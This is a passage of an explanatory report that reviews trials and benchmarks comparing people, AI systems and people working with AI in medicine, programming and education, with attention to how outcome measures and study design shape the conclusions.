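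In the invented scans, the doctor who scores 80 adds ten errors to the AI's work and removes five. If the five would have been more than twice as harmful, on average, as the ten, the doctor's check reduces the total harm even though it lowers the score. But the doctor may not catch the worst errors, and could wrongly overrule the AI on the most serious scan. An evaluator who thinks human review protects against disasters should record how serious each added and removed error was.

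### Clinicians who improved but trailed the model

Khosravi and Huo reanalysed 8,723 readings of chest X-rays and possible melanomas (a skin cancer). Each reading had three probabilities: one from the clinician alone, one from the clinician with AI and one from the model alone. They scored each probability as 1 minus its Brier score, so higher is better.

| Setting | Gain over the clinician | Gain over the AI | Share of the AI's lead that clinicians captured |
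|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, design 2, no patient history | 0.006 | −0.018 | 24% |
| Chest X-ray, design 2, with history | 0.002 | −0.014 | 14% |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, no history | 0.019 | −0.025 | 43% |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, with history | 0.011 | −0.016 | 40% |
| Melanoma, AI advice | 0.084 | −0.021 | 80% |
| Melanoma, AI advice with explanations | 0.071 | −0.033 | 68% |

The signs are the same in every row, but the practical implications differ. The last column divides the clinicians' gain by the gap between the clinicians' and the model's solo scores. Clinicians looking for melanoma closed most of that gap. Those reading chest X-rays closed less than half of it, and in the two settings with patient histories, the gain was small enough to be due to chance.

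The six settings come from only two studies, so they aren't six independent confirmations. Some clinicians also saw the same case more than once, and an earlier reading could have influenced a later one. The readings were research exercises and didn't decide anyone's treatment. Three of the seven studies that Campagner and colleagues collected did show synergy, which suggests that clinicians can sometimes improve on AI.

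Khosravi and Huo point out that a hospital already using AI sees only the joint result, because nobody records what the doctor or the model would have done alone. To score either one alone, people or the model have to redo some of the cases, and most of the paper is about how to choose which ones.

### A benchmark built for collaboration

*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, gives the opposite result. In the study, 45 students and recent graduates, all experienced programmers, each did four programming tasks. They did two without AI and two with GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, and had an hour for each. A full pass meant passing every test, including tests of speed and memory use. A partial pass gave credit for the share of tests passed.

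| Condition | Full pass | Partial pass |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.67% | 19.23% |
| AI with minimal intervention | 2.89% | 30.13% |
| Human alone | 18.89% | 33.53% |
| Human with AI | 31.11% | 50.27% |

In the second condition, a researcher stepped in only when the agent's procedure broke down, and did not help with the programming. The AI in this table is Claude Sonnet 4, the best of five models that Copilot offered in July 2025. All five are now well out of date.

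On full passes, a person and the AI together scored 12 points higher than a person alone and 30 points higher than the AI with minimal intervention, which is clear synergy. The gap between the two solo scores depends heavily on the scoring rule. People alone scored six and a half times as high as the AI on full passes, but only about three points higher under partial credit. The AI's programs did much of what the task required but almost never all of it, so it is useful as a programmer's assistant but would be a poor replacement.

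Luo and colleagues chose the tasks so that AI would fail them. They included a type of task only if a baseline model solved at most 5% of 20 versions of it and each of a set of leading models solved at most 10% of another ten. The tasks had vague requirements, diagrams and poorly documented old code, all of which the models of the time handled badly. The near-zero score for the AI alone therefore results from how the tasks were selected, and is little evidence of how well AI does on programming in general.

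The same selection almost guarantees that the pair will outscore the AI. If doctors were tested only on the 15 scans that the AI misreads in the invented example, the AI would score zero. A doctor working alone would get 10 right, and a doctor who used the AI but overrode it on only half of those 10 would get 5 right. The pair would beat the AI, even though using it had halved the doctor's score.

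The gain over the human is therefore the more informative result in CentaurEval, because choosing tasks that AI fails doesn't automatically produce it. The benchmark's design still favours this gain, because Luo and colleagues included repetitive work that takes a long time by hand, and unfamiliar algorithms and programming tools that a person without AI would struggle to use within the hour. The result is good evidence that people can use an AI productively on tasks it can't finish alone, but weak evidence of how often such tasks come up at work.

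Luo and colleagues acknowledge that whether a task needs collaboration depends on the model. If a current agent could do most of these tasks by itself, the benchmark might show the same pattern as the clinical studies, with people doing better with the AI than without it but worse than the AI alone. Repeating all four conditions with new models would show whether that has happened. Updating only the AI's score would compare a new agent with people using an assistant from 2025.

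### Answers that neither party had alone

The CentaurEval scores don't fit the formula with a and b. People alone passed 18.89% of tasks and the AI alone passed 0.67%, so if they had collaborated only by choosing between two finished programs, they could have passed at most 19.56%. Their joint score was more than 11 points higher than that.

A person and an AI can build a program together. The person can work out what a vague request means, and the AI can then write code that the person would not have had time to write. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) makes the general point that exchanging information can lead to an answer that neither party first proposed. If the doctor and the AI do more than compare their first answers, they may still correctly read the 5 invented scans that both would misread alone.

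Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, tested whether conversation makes that difference. They analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while chatting with one of two models from 2024. Working alone, people got 55.5% right, GPT-4o 71% and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B 39%. After adjusting for question difficulty and people's ability, pairs scored an estimated 24 points higher than people alone with GPT-4o and 16 points higher with Llama. With both models, pairs did better than either the person or the model alone.

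The gain with Llama is more surprising, because copying a model that is right 39% of the time would have lowered most people's scores. People also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone, possibly because a model that fails on a whole problem can still give useful answers about part of it. Riedl and Weidmann checked for an effect of order and found that having already seen the questions didn't explain the gain.

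The same analysis was then applied to an older experiment in which 1,621 people saw an AI's answer and explanation but couldn't reply. Almost all of their gain came from deferring to the AI when it was right, and they got only 21% to 38% of the gain that perfect choices would have given them. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with the AI did worse than people without it.

This is a good reason not to apply results about one-way advice to chatbots, but conversation doesn't guarantee synergy. *AutoAnalysis* covers generative AI, much of it conversational, and still finds an average loss. The two experiments that Riedl and Weidmann compared also had different questions, participants and models, so the ability to reply may account for only part of the difference in results.

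A joint score also depends on who the person is. Riedl and Weidmann estimated each participant's ability to solve problems alone and, separately, with AI. The two abilities were related, but at least 38% of the variation in ability with AI was unrelated to ability alone. People who were better at working out what information the AI had did better with it, but were no better alone. So an employer who tests programmers without AI and then has them use it on the job may not hire the ones who will do best.

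## Medical studies of doctors and patients using AI

Several randomised trials in medicine have compared an AI's score with the scores of the people who use it. The best known is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). In late 2023, it randomly assigned 50 American doctors to work through written cases with or without GPT-4, then the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT. Both groups could also use their usual resources, such as Google or the medical reference UpToDate. Each doctor had an hour for up to six cases. The cases were based on real patients and had never been published, so the model couldn't have seen them in training.

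Doctors using GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points (95% interval −4 to 8), which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. After adjustment, it scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, though the interval was wide (2 to 30). A hospital that saw only GPT-4's own score would have expected it to help doctors far more than it did.

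### What the reasoning score rewards

These percentages are scores on a 19-point marking scheme, not the share of patients correctly diagnosed. For each case, the doctors wrote three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps, such as tests.

| Part of the answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Three plausible diagnoses | 3 |
| Findings that support each one | 6 |
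| Findings that count against each one | 6 |
| Final diagnosis | 2 |
| Next steps | 2 |

A doctor who chose the wrong final diagnosis but did everything else perfectly would get 17 points, or 89%. A doctor who listed three plausible diagnoses, picked the right one and ordered the right tests, but wrote down no evidence, would get 7 points, or 37%. Goh and colleagues wanted to score the reasoning as well as the diagnosis, but their scheme, like others of this kind, probably favours models because they write at length.

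The final diagnosis was a secondary outcome. Doctors with GPT-4 had 1.9 times the odds of getting it at least partly right, with a confidence interval from 0.9 to 4.0. If 60% of doctors without GPT-4 had got it right (an invented figure), that would mean 74% with it, a gain many hospitals would pay for. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, so the trial doesn't establish a benefit. But its evidence against an effect is weaker for the diagnosis than for the reasoning score.

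The same group's second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), tested management decisions, such as whether to operate or wait. Ninety-two doctors worked on five cases that unfolded in stages. Those with GPT-4 scored 43.0%, compared with 35.7% for those without it, an adjusted gain of 6.5 points. But longer answers tended to score higher, by about 0.3 points for every 100 characters, and accounting for length reduced the gain to 3.7 points.

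The lower figure may understate GPT-4's benefit, since an answer can be longer because GPT-4 reminded the doctor of something important. But the scoring didn't deduct points for bad advice, so it rewarded guessing. When the researchers rated harm separately, 7.7% of the answers with GPT-4 and 7.5% of those without it could have caused severe harm. The trial is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 helped doctors think of more of the right things, but not that it made their decisions safer.

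### Changing the interface and training the doctors

In the management trial, doctors with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone, which scored 43.7%. In the 2024 trial, doctors with GPT-4 did far worse than GPT-4 alone. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* also lists a trial by McDuff and colleagues, published in 2025, in which 20 doctors used an older Google model to work on hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine.

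| Trial | Doctors without the AI | Doctors with the AI | AI alone | Share of the AI's lead that doctors gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning, ordinary chatbot | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Journal cases, Google model | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |
| Management decisions, ordinary chatbot | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| Diagnostic reasoning, redesigned workflow | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |

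*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), the source of the last row, reused the cases and marking scheme from the 2024 trial but changed how doctors worked with GPT-4. Seventy doctors pasted each case into a version of GPT-4 with prewritten instructions. The doctor and the AI each analysed the case, and the system then listed where they agreed and disagreed and commented on each diagnosis. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first averaged 85%, while those who answered first and then revised their answer averaged 82%.

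GPT-4 alone had a median score of 90%, close to the 92% in the earlier trial, so a better model doesn't explain the improvement. Everett and colleagues attribute it to the redesign. They are probably right, but none of their doctors used the ordinary chatbot, and doctors had also become more used to AI. In the 2024 trial, 16% of doctors had never used the chatbot, while in the newer one 9% had never used generative AI.

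The 75% baseline was the average score on the first answers from doctors who saw the AI second. Their 7-point gain therefore includes any improvement they would have made by reviewing the case again without AI. The AI-first group's 10-point gain doesn't, because it compares their answers with the first answers of different doctors. Among doctors who saw the AI second, marks for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

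The largest gain came from a study in Pakistan. According to LUMS, a university there, 58 doctors completed 20 hours of training in how to use AI, including how to recognise its mistakes. Those who then had GPT-4o scored 71% on diagnostic reasoning, against 43% for those with conventional online resources. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a design in which both groups received the training, so the 28-point difference is the effect of access to AI among trained doctors. Measuring the effect of training would require a third group with AI but no training. A newer model and a lower starting score could also explain some of the difference from the 2-point gain in 2024.

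### Where members of the public lost the answer

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,298 adults in the UK, most of whom, unlike doctors, don't know which details of a case are important. Participants imagined themselves as the patient in one of ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They had to name conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different model from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A fourth group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge.

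Given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The transcripts show at what point the relevant conditions were missed.

| Stage | Cases with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model reads the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model mentions it while chatting with a person | 69% (average of the three models) |
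| Person includes it in the final answer | Under 34.5% |

The models scored about 26 points lower in conversations with people than when given the scenario directly. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that the person's first message left out relevant information in 16. The person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

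The second loss was larger, at 34 points or more, and came from cases where the model mentioned a relevant condition but the person left it out of the final answer. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were correct. People listed 1.3 on average, of which 39% were correct, so they did only slightly better than picking at random from the model's suggestions. The scoring rule accounts for some of the loss, because it gives credit for any one relevant condition and a longer list is more likely to include one.

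The models alone were much less accurate at choosing what to do than at naming conditions, with 56.3% correct. People using them chose correctly at most 44.2% of the time, a gap of about 12 points, compared with 60 for naming conditions.

Whether the chatbots seem to have done harm also depends on which outcome is used. People without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, but the groups didn't differ significantly in deciding what to do. On the project's web page, Bean and colleagues say that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. The trial supports this for naming conditions. For deciding whether to call an ambulance, which probably matters more to the patient, it supports only the weaker claim that these chatbots didn't help.

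The participants weren't ill, and newer models may be better at asking for missing details. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but are unsure whether people using those models would do any better.

### Faster, but no more accurate

Prof. Valmed is a language-model system that doctors in the European Union can buy as a certified medical product. Kremer, Knitza and colleagues tested it in the ALLIANCE trial, posted as a preprint in 2026. They asked 82 doctors in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists, to diagnose three rare rheumatic diseases. Half had the software, and the other half could use any resource except language models. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports the trial's results.

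| Outcome | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Correct diagnosis among up to three | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

Only the difference in time was statistically significant, so a hospital could reasonably conclude that the software saves time on cases like these. With about 120 answers in each group, the margin of error on a difference in accuracy is roughly 12 points, which is too wide to show that the faster diagnoses were just as accurate.

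Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) describes a trial in which doctors gave a diagnosis before and after consulting either AI software or ordinary resources. Accuracy rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with the software and from 23.3% to 35.0% with ordinary resources. Without the control group, the software would have appeared to improve accuracy by half.

The doctors' accuracy was disappointing for a different reason than in the 2024 trial. In that trial, GPT-4 alone scored far higher than the doctors, who failed to benefit from it. Prof. Valmed alone was right 33.3% of the time, the same as the doctors, so copying its answers would not have changed their score. With three cases, 33.3% could mean that the software solved one case every time and never solved the other two. Another set of cases might give a quite different result.

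The doctors were also overconfident. After using the software, their average confidence was 57%, but they were right 33% of the time. Overconfidence grew in the other group too, so the software can't be the only cause.

AI help doesn't always save time either. Doctors with GPT-4 in the management trial took about two minutes longer per case. *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*, a trial by Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, found almost the reverse of ALLIANCE. Students with a language model were more accurate than both students without one and the model alone, but they took 505 seconds per case instead of 287.

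### Four outcomes from one mammography trial

The trials discussed so far all used written cases, but *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports on about 106,000 women who attended breast screening in Sweden. Under standard screening, two radiologists read every scan. Under AI-supported screening, the AI's assessment determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan, and the AI helped them spot cancers (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*).

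| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% | Screening with AI finds more cancers |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% | It does so without more false alarms |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | It doesn't miss many more cancers |
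| Radiologists' reading workload (interim result) | 44% lower | | It saves radiologists' work |

The third row, interval cancers, was the trial's main outcome. These are cancers that appear between screenings, and they include those that the radiologists missed. There were 12% fewer of them with AI, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. According to ReachMD, a medical education site, the trial aimed to show that AI didn't raise the rate by more than 20%, so it didn't need to find a reduction.

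The rates in HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. A rough calculation from those counts gives a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more interval cancers with AI, just inside the 20% limit for noninferiority. Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reported that AI reduces interval cancer diagnosis by 12%, which presents evidence that AI is not much worse as evidence that it is better.

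Sensitivity improved significantly, but this is easy to overinterpret because most of the improvement comes from finding extra cancers at screening, and only a little from having fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. The published figures imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, which fits the 29% increase in detection that AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* gives from earlier results. If the AI group had found the same 340 cancers but had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78%.

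Two randomly chosen groups of the same size should develop about the same number of cancers, yet doctors had diagnosed about 65 more in the AI group. The extra cancers all count as successes when sensitivity is calculated. Some would presumably have been found later anyway, and finding those early may save lives. Others might never have caused symptoms, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need.

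For a screening service short of radiologists, the workload result may be the strongest reason to adopt the system, provided the other outcomes are no worse. The trial doesn't show whether such a service needs radiologists at all, because no group had its scans read by the AI alone.

A smaller study shows even more directly that the conclusion depends on which outcome is measured. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer.

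| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scans read correctly | 562 | 610 |
| Cancers missed | 72 | 95 |
| False alarms | 124 | 53 |

AI made the radiologists more accurate, but it also made them miss more cancers. The unusual mix of scans probably contributed. In ordinary screening, radiologists had cleared 98% of these healthy women, but in the study they cleared only 67% without AI. The AI had been set up for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and it seems to have led them to return towards their usual habits. The result therefore doesn't contradict the Swedish trial.

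### Explanations for the gap between an AI and its users

Researchers have suggested that doctors may get little benefit from a good AI because they ask it poor questions, are unfamiliar with the tool, distrust its answers or stick to their first idea. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the 2024 trial tested none of these explanations. Later studies support some of them more than others.

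Poor questions clearly matter for the public, since more than half of the first messages that Bean and colleagues examined were incomplete. For doctors, the evidence is indirect. Goh and colleagues refined their instructions to GPT-4 over several rounds before testing it alone, while the doctors got a blank chat window and no training. Some of GPT-4's lead may therefore come from the refined instructions. The gap was much smaller in Everett and colleagues' trial, which used prewritten instructions, but that trial changed other things too.

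There is little evidence that unfamiliarity with the chatbot was to blame. In the 2024 trial, the chatbot was associated with a 5-point gain (interval −7 to 16) among doctors who already used it more than once a month, and a half-point loss (−8 to 7) among the rest. The two intervals overlap heavily.

Distrust of AI could explain the results of the seven clinical studies described earlier, in which clinicians often rejected correct advice. It fits Bean and colleagues' results less well. Their participants left out correct suggestions, but they may have been unable to tell which were correct, and two seemed to follow the AI because it sounded human or confident. In ALLIANCE, the researchers saw signs of over-reliance on the software and little sign of under-reliance. Encouraging doctors to trust AI more would have helped in some of these studies and done harm in others.

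The best evidence on anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one has seen, comes from Everett and colleagues. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis before forming their own scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it afterwards, as one would expect if doctors hold on to their own first answers. However, total scores did not differ significantly.

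The AI also anchored on the doctor's diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, despite instructions to disregard them, and 3% of the time when it hadn't. An AI that repeats the doctor's ideas is less likely to suggest a diagnosis the doctor missed, so a system meant to give a second opinion should finish its own analysis before it receives the doctor's.

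## Trials of what AI help adds to work, learning and misuse

Outside medicine, researchers have run similar trials to test whether AI makes programmers faster, helps students learn more, or could help an amateur do something dangerous.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers measuring uplift can't observe how one person would do on the same task both with and without AI, so they randomly assign who gets it and compare the two groups. Comparing programmers who already use AI with those who don't isn't good enough, because the keenest adopters may have been faster to begin with.

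Researchers can also randomise tasks instead of people. If a coin flip decides which of a programmer's 20 tasks allow AI, researchers compare that programmer's own tasks with one another, so differences in skill between people matter much less.

A trial measures what AI adds to the tools the control group already has, such as web search. Keeping the control group from using AI is hard. In pilots for a study of programmers, Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found that 35% of the control group used AI anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. They switched to a recruitment platform that let them record people's screens. *STREAM (ChemBio)* lists less obvious ways AI help can reach the control group, such as search engines with built-in AI, chatbot use after hours, and tips from people in the other group. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 40% to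 60%, but a quarter of the control group secretly uses it. The control group then scores 45%, and the apparent gain falls from 20 points to 15.

People in the AI group may also ignore the AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) randomly allowed some of 211 American undergraduates to use AI while studying an unfamiliar topic. Permission raised scores by 6.7 points on a test taken immediately afterwards, but only about two-thirds of the students with permission used AI. If permission did not affect the other students' scores, the gain among those who used AI was about 10 points (6.7 ÷ 0.67). The 6.7-point estimate is the relevant one for a college deciding whether to permit AI, and the 10-point estimate for a student deciding whether to use it.

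Researchers need to choose the outcome measure in advance, or they can pick whichever one came out best. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that AI can raise a score by making answers longer or more fluent, without improving the ability in question. It also recommends using the same version of the model throughout, since an update halfway through changes what is being tested.

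Every trial misses some people because they refuse to take part or drop out. If they are the people who would gain most from AI, the trial will underestimate how much AI helps.

A benchmark score can't replace such a trial, because it doesn't measure how people would do without the AI, what they would ask it, or whether they would recognise a good answer. An AI that solves 40% of problems could help people more than one that solves 90%, if the first solves problems they get stuck on and the second solves only those they can already solve. In the best-known medical trial, GPT-4 scored 92% alone but raised doctors' scores by only 2 points.

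### Experienced programmers in 2025

In the best-known trial of AI at work, METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards for new code.

The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it. When they could, they were free to choose any tool or none, and mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When they couldn't, they still had search engines. Becker and colleagues estimated

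change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The developers took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%, so the slowdown may have been slight. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks done with AI happened to be a little harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% estimate adjusts for this.

The developers forecast that a task that would take an hour without AI would take about 46 minutes with it, while experts in economics and machine learning forecast about 37 minutes. After the study, the developers believed that such a task had taken 48 minutes with AI, but the measured time was 71 minutes.

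Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. One is that the developers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add. Another is that the AI's code was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They warned against concluding that AI slows programmers in general. Someone starting a small program or working on unfamiliar code might well save time. In an earlier trial by Peng and colleagues, AI cut the time programmers took to build a very basic web server by 56%. The tools in both trials are long out of date.

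### Measured time, self-report and output counts

The 2025 trial gives three quite different impressions of AI, depending on the outcome.

| Outcome | Result with AI | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Time on tasks chosen in advance | 19% longer | Working on several tasks at once, or doing a more thorough job |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% shorter | Nobody does the same task both ways |
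| Lines of code per hour of forecast work | 47% more | Longer code that does the same thing |

Counting lines of code would have made AI look like a success. If a task took 19% longer and produced 47% more code, the developers wrote roughly 24% more lines per hour but finished about 16% fewer tasks per hour. Other studies of programmers at work have reported gains of 14% to 51% in lines of code, number of changes, or similar counts. Those gains may be real, since the settings were different, but Becker and colleagues point out that these counts can also rise when people write wordier code or split one job into several smaller ones.

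Some of the extra code may have been tests or documentation that a developer would otherwise have skipped, in which case the time measure understates what AI contributed. Becker and colleagues found mixed evidence on this.

The measured times also came from the developers, who logged how long they spent on each task. The researchers could partly check these logs against screen recordings. The contrast between 19% slower and 20% faster is therefore between the developers' task-by-task records and their overall impression at the end.

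Such impressions are sometimes accurate. When Contractor and Reyes asked students how much AI had changed their scores, those with access estimated a gain of 3.8 points, close to the 5.1 points measured a week after the study session. Students without access thought it would have raised their scores by 25.2 points. But METR's developers had used AI for many hours and still got the direction of the effect wrong, so a staff survey isn't a reliable way for a company to find out whether AI saves time.

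### When developers won't work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then many developers were using agents. METR (2026) published the trial's estimates in February but called them an unreliable guide to the real effect.

| Developers | Time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
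| Returning developers, late 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, late 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The main problem was that more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

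In a hypothetical trial, a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI makes no difference to seven of them and cuts the other three to half an hour each, so the total falls from 20 hours to 15.5, a saving of 22.5%. If the developer keeps two of those three out of the trial, the remaining eight tasks take 16 hours by hand and 14.5 with AI, and the measured saving is only about 9%.

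METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates. An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), gives this some support. It estimated a speed-up of 6% across all the tasks and 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers held back mostly tasks of that kind, the overall figure is too low. But 12% is still modest, and the tasks they submitted may not resemble the ones they held back.

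Developers' refusal to work without AI shows that they prefer having it, but not necessarily that it makes them faster. Some developers in the 2025 trial found that work took less effort with AI, even though it slowed developers down on average. METR's belief that AI had become more helpful by early 2026 also rests partly on interviews with developers. That belief is probably right, given how much the tools had improved, but we can't tell from the trial how much more helpful AI had become.

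Agents make time harder to measure, too. Suppose a developer sets agents to work at once on three tasks that would each take an hour by hand, and finishes all three after 90 minutes. The developer has saved half the time, but if they log 90 minutes for each task, AI will appear to have made them 50% slower.

METR is considering shorter trials with better pay, trials that randomise developers instead of tasks, and a return to fixed tasks that researchers choose. Fixed tasks would stop developers from holding tasks back, but those who won't work without AI could still stay away. METR's later pilot with Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 avoided that problem only because it had no group working without AI. Such a group may also become a less realistic comparison as fewer people remember how they worked before AI.

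### Practice with AI and exams without it

An employer may care only about the finished work, but a teacher also wants to know what students can do after the AI is taken away. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested this with nearly a thousand high school students in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, which the journal PNAS published in 2025. According to PsyPost, the trial took place in about fifty classrooms at a school in Turkey, over four 90-minute maths sessions.

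Some students practised with GPT Base, a plain chatbot running on GPT-4. Others had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but gave teacher-designed hints instead of the solution. A third group had no AI. All three groups later took an exam without AI.

| Compared with students who never had AI | Practice | Later exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | Most of the harm removed |

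These are percentages of the control group's grade, not points. Suppose, for illustration, that the control group had averaged 40 out of 100 both times. Students with GPT Base would then have averaged 59 in practice and 33 in the exam, and students with GPT Tutor would have averaged 91 in practice. Both chatbots would have looked worth buying to a school that saw only the practice grades. But even for the tutor, Bastani and colleagues claim only that its safeguards largely prevented the harm, which is much less than a 127% improvement in learning.

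The researchers think students used the plain chatbot as a crutch. The students may not have noticed, since Knowledge at Wharton reports that those who used AI were too optimistic about their learning.

Shen and Tamkin found something similar among adults, in a study from Anthropic. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with a library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 4.15 points lower out of 27, which is about 15% of the marks, though the paper reports 17%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to the people without AI having run into more errors and fixed them themselves.

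The AI group wasn't significantly faster in the main study, but this result depended on what help the control group had. In the last pilot, with 20 people, the AI group was faster, partly because people without AI got stuck on ordinary programming syntax. The researchers then gave everyone syntax hints for the main study. That makes sense for studying how people learn a new library, but an employer whose staff get stuck on syntax might find the pilot's comparison more realistic.

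How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Four people who had it write all their code finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39% on the quiz, while seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. But participants chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or better at learning.

In Contractor and Reyes's study, students who had AI led those without it by 6.7 points straight after the session and still led by 5.1 points a week later. Students with AI were more likely to break the rules on the first test, so cheating may explain some of the early lead, but the researchers estimate that it explains a third at most.

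Incentives may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Shen and Tamkin told people to work as fast as they could and paid everyone the same. Contractor and Reyes rewarded correct answers with lottery tickets and told students that their performance would affect their payment. The students therefore had a reason to learn the material and little to gain by finishing early. Contractor and Reyes note that many students use AI to save time in ordinary coursework.

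Their essays are the clearest example of how an assisted score and a later unaided score can differ. The figures are gains in overall essay quality, in standard deviations, over students without AI.

| How students used AI | Essay written with AI available | Essay a week later, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly to do the work for them | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| Mainly to explain things | 0.05 | 0.22 |

The 0.22 could be due to chance, and students chose how to use AI here too. Still, a teacher judging by the first essay would recommend the approach that seems to have taught students nothing about writing the second.

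Other trials mostly fit this pattern. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 people, who did better while they had AI and about 0.42 standard deviations worse afterwards without it. The harm was concentrated among those who asked for solutions instead of hints. Contractor and Reyes compared 22 estimates from 13 other experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. Losses often came when AI could do the practice for the learner, and gains when it acted as a coach.

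The consistency of these results is more persuasive than any one of them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a threshold of p = 0.005 for new causal claims, a tenth of the usual 0.05. Neither Shen and Tamkin's quiz result (p = 0.010) nor Contractor and Reyes's first test (p = 0.034) meets it.

An assisted score measures what people can produce while they have AI, and a later unaided score measures what they have learned. Someone who writes routine letters and will always have AI may reasonably care only about the assisted score. Programmers are a harder case because they will probably have AI at work but need enough skill to notice its mistakes. The most relevant test for them might be a later one in which they work with AI-written code that contains planted errors. Shen and Tamkin's quiz covers some of the necessary skills, but it doesn't measure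 how well people check an AI's work while using it.

### Novices in safety assessments

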